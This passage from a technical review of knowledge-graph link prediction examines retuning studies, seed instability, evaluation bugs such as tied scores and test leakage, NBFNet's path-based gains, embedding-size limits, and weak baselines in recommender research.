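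They also found that batch size could change MRR on FB15k by up to 0.1, and that the batch size that worked better with reciprocal relations worked worse without them. When settings interact like this, a ranking of their importance holds only for a particular model, dataset and set of other choices.

Ruffinelli's thesis has a similar result for DistMult, whose symmetric scores had seemed to limit it on WN18. Kadlec and colleagues' single DistMult model had an MRR of 0.797 on that dataset. In the common setup, DistMult reached 0.941, close to ComplEx's 0.951. The best combination used reciprocal relations and scored 0.098 higher than the best one without them, although this too is a comparison of whole combinations. With reciprocal relations, DistMult uses one relation vector to predict tails and another to predict heads, so each vector has to rank candidates in only one direction. The formula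 is still symmetric, but a change in the training method seems to have removed most of the harm in the usual ranking test.

### What the search missed

The study capped embeddings at 512 numbers, and larger models did better. The strongest was ComplEx-N3, Lacroix and colleagues' version of ComplEx with reciprocal relations, a cubic penalty and 2,000 complex numbers per entity. Ruffinelli and colleagues quote its MRR as 0.370 on FB15k-237 and 0.490 on WN18RR, above all the retuned scores. (The table in Lacroix and colleagues' own paper has 0.37 and 0.48.)

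On FB15k-237, the retuned ComplEx already used cross-entropy, Adagrad, an L3 penalty and reciprocal relations. It may therefore have scored 0.022 lower mainly because its embeddings were smaller, or because it used sampled negatives instead of all entities. On WN18RR, large embeddings are not essential, since Ruffinelli and colleagues had found a ComplEx in preliminary runs that also reached 0.490 with embeddings of size 100.

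That result also shows a limit of the search, which missed a setting for ComplEx that was 0.015 better than the one it found. For RESCAL on FB15k-237, a preliminary run was 0.006 better, and another team had reported a TransE result that was 0.020 better. Some gaps between the retuned models are just as small. For instance, ComplEx leads RESCAL by only 0.008 on WN18RR, and a second search of the same length might reverse their order. The small standard deviations do not rule this out, because they measure only the variation from retraining with the same combination of settings.

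TransE had the least thorough search. For the thesis, Ruffinelli added binary cross-entropy as a third option for TransE, which expanded the search to 90 combinations. Its MRR rose from 0.313 to 0.330 on FB15k-237 but only from 0.228 to 0.233 on WN18RR. Much of its deficit on FB15k-237 therefore came from its training, while its deficit on WN18RR seems to come from its architecture.

Ruffinelli also ran RotatE in the common setup. It scored 0.333 on FB15k-237 and 0.478 on WN18RR, close to its published results. It scored below RESCAL, ComplEx, DistMult and ConvE on FB15k-237 and slightly above all of them on WN18RR.

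The scores for TuckER and SACN are still only quoted from other papers, which is a particular problem on WN18RR. Some of its test triples contain entities that never appear in training, so the models have no basis for ranking them. LibKGE counts these triples, but some other programs leave them out. When Ruffinelli left them out, ComplEx rose from 0.475 to 0.509, and RESCAL, DistMult and ConvE gained about as much. That gain is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four models.

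### An old model is not a small one

RESCAL's strong result might suggest that a simple model had beaten more complicated ones. But its formula is short only on paper, because every relation needs a full matrix. The best RESCAL on FB15k-237 had embeddings of size 128, and the best DistMult had size 256 and two vectors per relation, one for each direction. Their parameter counts are:

RESCAL: 14,505 × 128 + 237 × 128² = 5,739,648

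DistMult: 14,505 × 256 + 2 × 237 × 256 = 3,834,624

RESCAL has about 50% more parameters, although its entity vectors are half as long. Two thirds of its parameters are in the relation matrices. ComplEx-N3 is much larger than either, with about 60 million parameters by the same count.

The 2020 version kept the scoring function of the 2011 method but little else. It used cross-entropy over all entities instead of squared error, the Adam optimizer instead of alternating least squares, and heavy dropout.

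RESCAL's large matrices can also be a weakness. On the original FB15k, its MRR in the thesis is 0.644, far below DistMult (0.841), ComplEx (0.838) and ConvE (0.825). Ruffinelli suspects overfitting, which is plausible because RESCAL has far less data per relation matrix on FB15k than on FB15k-237. Each matrix holds 16,384 numbers at size 128. FB15k has 1,345 relations with an average of 359 training triples each, while FB15k-237 has 237 relations with an average of 1,148.

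Results on CoDEx, a benchmark drawn from Wikidata in three sizes, are mixed too. The LibKGE page lists RESCAL behind ComplEx on the small (0.404 vs. 0.465) and medium (0.317 vs. 0.337) versions, but ahead on the large one (0.304 vs. 0.294). The 2020 study showed that RESCAL was still competitive, but not that it was the best model in general.

### Does equal MRR mean equal models?

MRR depends only on the rank of the correct answer. If two models both rank it third, they get the same score even if they rank entirely different answers first and second. Anyone who used their top predictions to fill in a graph would then add different facts.

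Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, measured how much a single model's predictions vary with the random seed, which controls the starting values, the order of the triples, the negative samples and the dropout. They trained seven models, including TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE but not RESCAL, on FB15k-237, WN18RR and the small version of CoDEx. After a brief search for each model's best combination of settings, they trained that combination five times with different seeds.

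MRR barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.003 or less in most cases, but the predictions changed a lot. Two runs of RotatE on FB15k-237 shared on average only 4.3 of their ten highest-ranked entities. For nearly a quarter of the questions, no entity was in the top ten of all five runs. For most combinations of model and dataset, runs agreed on the top answer about 60% of the time or less, so if each run added its top answer to the graph, about 40% of the added triples would differ.

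On WN18RR, two RotatE runs shared on average only 2.3 of the top ten. That figure is weaker evidence because this RotatE was poorly tuned, with an average MRR of 0.326, compared with 0.478 in Ruffinelli's setup. But better tuning does not guarantee agreement. Méroué and colleagues found that the worst combinations were the least stable, but saw no clear difference in stability between the best and median combinations. Training on a different type of graphics card, with all the seeds fixed, caused about as much disagreement as changing the seeds.

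These comparisons are between runs of the same model, so they do not show how much the predictions of RESCAL and ComplEx differ. Comparing the two would also require measuring how much runs of each model disagree. If two runs of one model disagree on 40% of their first answers, the same amount of disagreement between two architectures is not evidence that they have learned different things.

Architectures did differ in how stable their predictions were between runs. Two runs of TransE gave the same first answer for at least 80% of queries and shared nearly eight of their top ten entities. TransE and ComplEx had the same average MRR on FB15k-237 in this study, 0.315, but TransE's predictions were much more repeatable.

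## How much of the reported progress was illusory, and which gains survive?

A higher published score can come from a new architecture, a better training method introduced alongside it, or a faulty test. Only the gains from a faulty test are illusory, but those from better training are wrongly credited to the architecture.

### Gains credited to the wrong cause

Ali and colleagues rebuilt 21 models in one software package and spent 24,804 GPU hours on them. They first tried to reproduce published scores with the original settings. Their summary lists 14 of 34 results as "soft-reproducible", meaning within 5% of the published figure (4 of 13 on FB15k, 5 of 13 on WN18, 2 of 3 on FB15k-237 and 3 of 5 on WN18RR). The summary doesn't count closer matches separately.

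Many of the problems came from the training method. TransE needed 4,000 passes through the WN18 training data to match its published result, although the original paper gives 1,000. The released code for ConvE uses reciprocal relations, which the paper does not mention and which seem essential to the model's scores. DistMult matched its published result on WN18 but not on FB15k, and it has no official code that might explain why. Only 6 of 15 papers came with both code and a full description of the experiments.

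Ali and colleagues tuned more than 1,000 combinations of architecture, loss, type of negatives and use of reciprocal relations. On WN18RR, this raised Hits@10 from 52.0% to 56.3% for ConvE, from 52.6% to 56.1% for TuckER and from 57.1% to 60.1% for RotatE. RotatE still reached 58.3% with embeddings of size 64, compared with 500 in the original. TransE scored 57.0%, above most published results for newer models, although Hits@10 overstates how well TransE performs on this benchmark.

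Newer models gain from tuning too, as Kadlec and colleagues had suspected. Architecture still made a difference in this study, since RotatE's best result was 7.5 points above DistMult's. Ali and colleagues found no loss that was best everywhere, though the margin loss did worst overall. In the Mannheim study, by contrast, cross-entropy was best for all five models.

Researchers had widely attributed the results of graph networks to message passing, which updates each entity's embedding with information from its neighbours in the graph. A scoring function such as DistMult or ConvE then scores the triples. In *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?*, Li, Shomer and colleagues (2022) took three such models, R-GCN, CompGCN and KBGAT, and replaced message passing with plain layers that process each entity on its own. With the same number and size of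 layers, the scores stayed roughly the same on every dataset. Sending the messages along random links instead of the graph's real ones also made little difference.

The negative examples mattered far more. The table shows MRR for each model with sampled negatives and with all entities:

| Model | FB15k-237, sampled | FB15k-237, all | WN18RR, sampled | WN18RR, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompGCN | 0.315 | 0.355 | 0.329 | 0.472 |
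| KBGAT | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.301 | 0.464 |
| R-GCN | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.430 | 0.445 |

R-GCN normally uses ten sampled negatives per triple, while CompGCN uses all entities. In this setup, CompGCN leads by 0.059 on FB15k-237. The lead shrinks to 0.021 when both use all entities. The remaining gap may come from the scoring function, which is ConvE in CompGCN and DistMult in R-GCN. KBGAT, which also uses ConvE in the table, drops to 0.334 with DistMult, the same score as R-GCN, although the two models pass messages differently.

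These results show that researchers had credited the wrong part of the architecture. Architecture still matters, because the scoring function is part of it. On WN18RR, R-GCN's Hits@1 fell from 38.6% to 17.4% when Li and colleagues replaced its DistMult scoring function with ConvE.

### Gains from faulty tests

Some published gains were suspiciously uneven. ConvKB, a convolutional model from 2018, had an MRR 22% above ConvE's on FB15k-237 but 42% below it on WN18RR. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, traced such results to errors in the evaluation. They reran six models on FB15k-237 with the original code and hyperparameters:

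| Model | Published MRR | Corrected MRR |
|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.353 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.243 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.150 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 |

Tied scores inflated the reported results of ConvKB and CapsE. On one test question, ConvKB gave 8,520 of the 14,541 wrong candidates the same score as the right answer. The evaluation code ranked the right answer ahead of every candidate it tied with, whereas a random order would put it behind about 4,260 of them on average. Under the code's rule, a model that gives every triple the same score gets a perfect MRR of 1.

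The ties arise from a common step in neural networks that sets negative numbers to zero. This step zeroed 87% of the values in ConvKB and 92% in CapsE, compared with 41% in ConvE. As a result, the final layer received similar inputs for many different triples. On average, 125 wrong candidates tied with the right answer in ConvKB and 197 in CapsE, while ConvE had almost no ties.

KBAT scores 0.157 under every tie-breaking method, so tie-breaking does not explain its drop. Its code had leaked test triples into the sampling of negatives, and the score fell when the leak was fixed. KBAT is the same model as KBGAT, for which Li and colleagues report 0.350 after training it in one stage instead of two and using ConvE as the scoring function. Sun and colleagues did not retune the models, so the corrected scores in the table are not the best these designs can achieve.

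Ali and colleagues found the same problem with SimplE. Its code limits scores to the range from −20 to 20, which can create ties at either end. SimplE's results on FB15k and WN18 were close to zero when tied candidates shared an average rank, and much higher when the correct answer was ranked first among them.

Other flaws affect all models. Freebase records a fact with several participants, such as an actor's role in a film, through an extra node that connects them. FB15k-237 replaces that node with direct links between the participants. *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li, 2025) reports that this conversion makes models look substantially better than they are.

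The usual test can also understate a model's accuracy. When Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues trained models on a random tenth of a large Freebase graph, then used the full graph to remove other true answers from the rankings, MRR rose by 4% to 7%. Neither flaw obviously favours new architectures over old ones. But the order of the models also differed between small and large graphs, so a lead on FB15k-237 may not carry over to a graph of realistic size.

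### A gain from following paths

The best evidence for an architectural gain comes from NBFNet, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*. The model has no entity embeddings and answers a question by combining the paths that lead from the known entity to each candidate. For example, it predicts that Oliver Hardy's nationality is American partly because the graph links him to the Scottish American ethnic group, and that group to the United States.

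The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impractical. NBFNet instead adapts the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes by updating every node of a network in rounds. For the question (h, r, ?), it works as follows:

1. The entity h starts with a learned vector for the relation r, and every other entity starts with zeros.
2. In each round, a message travels along every link. It combines the vector at the start of the link with a vector for the link's own relation, for instance by multiplying them position by position as DistMult does.
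3. At each entity, the network merges the incoming messages with the entity's starting vector.
4. After six rounds, a small network converts each entity's vector into the probability that it is the answer.

Suppose each vector is a single number, h starts at 1, messages multiply and merging adds. One route from h to t has links with weights 0.5 and 0.8, and another has links with weights 0.9 and 0.2. After two rounds, the value at t is:

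(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.58

The value covers both routes, even though the method never listed them. The real model uses 32 numbers per entity, learns how to merge messages, and weights each link according to the question. Because it learns only about relations, it can answer questions about a new graph whose entities were not in its training data. It also needs about 3 million parameters on FB15k-237, a tenth as many as the TransE model that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison.

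NBFNet's MRR was 0.415 on FB15k-237 and 0.551 on WN18RR. Zhu and colleagues copied most of their embedding baselines from earlier papers, including the old FB15k-237 scores for DistMult and ComplEx. Better baselines remove much of the apparent lead over ComplEx on that benchmark:

- 0.168 over the copied ComplEx score
- 0.067 over the ComplEx retuned in 2020
- 0.045 over ComplEx-N3

Nearly three quarters of the margin over ComplEx therefore came from a weak baseline. The remaining margin is still far larger than the differences of 0.001 that separated the best old and new models in 2020. On WN18RR, NBFNet leads ComplEx-N3 by 0.061 and HAKE, the strongest baseline in its own paper, by 0.054. Gul and Bhat (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, point out that model rankings often change with the measure or the benchmark, but NBFNet beat its baselines on every measure on both benchmarks.

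The paper's experiments suggest that longer paths produced much of the gain. With two rounds of message passing, NBFNet scored 0.345 on FB15k-237, about the same as the retuned ComplEx. It scored 0.409 with four rounds, 0.415 with six and 0.416 with eight. The method of merging messages also mattered, since using a simple sum lowered the score from 0.415 to 0.388.

The loss function probably doesn't explain NBFNet's gain, because NBFNet used binary cross-entropy with sampled negatives, not the cross-entropy that had helped the older models. Zhu and colleagues also hid the direct links between the two entities in a training question, which pushed the model to use longer paths and may have contributed to the gain. NBFNet is slower than R-GCN, taking 4 minutes to run the FB15k-237 test compared with 18 seconds on the same hardware.

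### ComplEx and DistMult under one training method

Among simpler scoring functions, the differences are much smaller. *Recipe-Controlled Decoder Audit for Structural Knowledge-Graph Completion* (Shan and Luo, 2026) compared ComplEx and DistMult with the same loss, optimizer and nominal embedding size. ComplEx led on all five standard graphs, by 0.005 on FB15k-237 and CoDEx-L, 0.006 on YAGO3-10, 0.010 on CoDEx-M and 0.012 on WN18RR.

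Several training choices had larger effects. Label smoothing moves part of the target probability from the right answer to the other entities to keep the model from becoming overconfident. Removing it lowered MRR by 0.041 on WN18RR. Returning to the older loss with 50 sampled negatives lowered MRR by 0.040 on YAGO3-10. Adding CompGCN's message passing to ComplEx raised MRR by 0.014 on FB15k-237 but lowered it by 0.007 to 0.061 on the other four graphs, which fits what Li and colleagues had found.

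On Kinship, a small graph of family ties among 104 members of an Aboriginal Australian people, ComplEx led by 0.143. DistMult's symmetry does not seem to fully explain this gap. Only about a fifth of Kinship's training triples also hold in reverse, but the share is even lower on UMLS, a small medical graph where ComplEx led by just 0.022. In an earlier batch of runs on UMLS, DistMult led by 0.036. Shan and Luo conclude that results on small graphs depend heavily on the details of training. They also acknowledge that one fixed method does not show how well each model would do with its own best settings.

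The absolute scores are harder to interpret than the differences. ComplEx reaches 0.538 on CoDEx-M, while the published baseline in the same paper is 0.337. Shan and Luo cite the standard test but add reversed triples only to the training data, so it is unclear whether they tested both tail prediction (h, r, ?) and head prediction (?, r, t). Testing only tail prediction could inflate the scores. On the many-to-many relations of FB15k-237, NBFNet's MRR is 0.456 for tails and 0.348 for heads. A comparison of ComplEx with DistMult is less affected, since both models were tested on the same queries.

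### A shared limit on large graphs

DistMult, ComplEx, RESCAL, CompGCN and ConvE all score each candidate by taking the dot product of its embedding and a single vector for the head and relation. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) proves that this linear output layer restricts the rankings a model can produce, however powerful its earlier layers are.

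For example, suppose embeddings have size 1, so the question is a single number, and three candidates have the embeddings −1, 0.5 and 2. If the question is positive, the candidates rank in the order 2, 0.5, −1. If it is negative, the order reverses. No question can produce the other four of the six possible orders.

In general, a model needs embeddings of size at least n − 1 to produce every ranking of n entities, or about 14,500 for FB15k-237. No real graph requires every ranking, so much smaller embeddings can be enough in practice. Badreddine and colleagues also calculate that, in principle, a size of 1,185 would be enough to separate true from false answers for FB15k-237, and sizes between 6,051 and 8,471 would be enough for three larger biomedical graphs. Smaller sizes might also be enough, and a perfect fit to known facts does not guarantee good predictions of missing ones.

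Their remedy is to compute several probability distributions over the entities, each from a different transformation of the question's vector, and to average them with learned weights. The average is no longer subject to the linear limit. With four distributions and embeddings of size 1,000, the mean gain in MRR across four models was:

| Graph | Entities | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 0.002 |
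| Hetionet | 45,158 | 0.035 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 0.024 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 0.021 |

This matches the prediction that the limit matters mainly on large, densely connected graphs. But the new layer also adds ordinary processing power. On ogbl-biokg, DistMult rose from 0.801 to 0.837, and a version with the extra processing but only one distribution reached 0.821, so more than half of the gain came without averaging. The gains were also smaller with embeddings of size 200, although one might expect the limit to be tighter there.

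The baselines may again have been tuned less thoroughly than the new model. Badreddine and colleagues took the baselines' settings from Ruffinelli and colleagues' study, which had tuned them on other graphs, but tuned the new layer on ogbl-biokg itself. On FB15k-237, their ordinary RESCAL reached at most 0.307, well below the 0.357 reported in 2020. The new layer raised this to 0.325, still below the 2020 result. The gains on larger graphs are more consistent, but fully tuning the ordinary models on those graphs might reduce them.

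### The same pattern in recommender systems

Weak baselines are also a problem in recommendation research. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined five neural systems that try to infer why a user is browsing, for instance to buy something for another person. They ran the original code on the original data and gave simpler, older methods 35 to 50 tuning trials per dataset. At least one older method consistently beat each of the five systems. In two cases, the supplied code and settings did not reproduce the published results. The original experiments for one system, KGIN, fixed every model's embedding size at 64 to make the comparison fair, so the baselines were not tuned on a setting that can matter a great deal. One of the KGIN datasets also had test data in the training set for 17,290 of its 23,566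 users.
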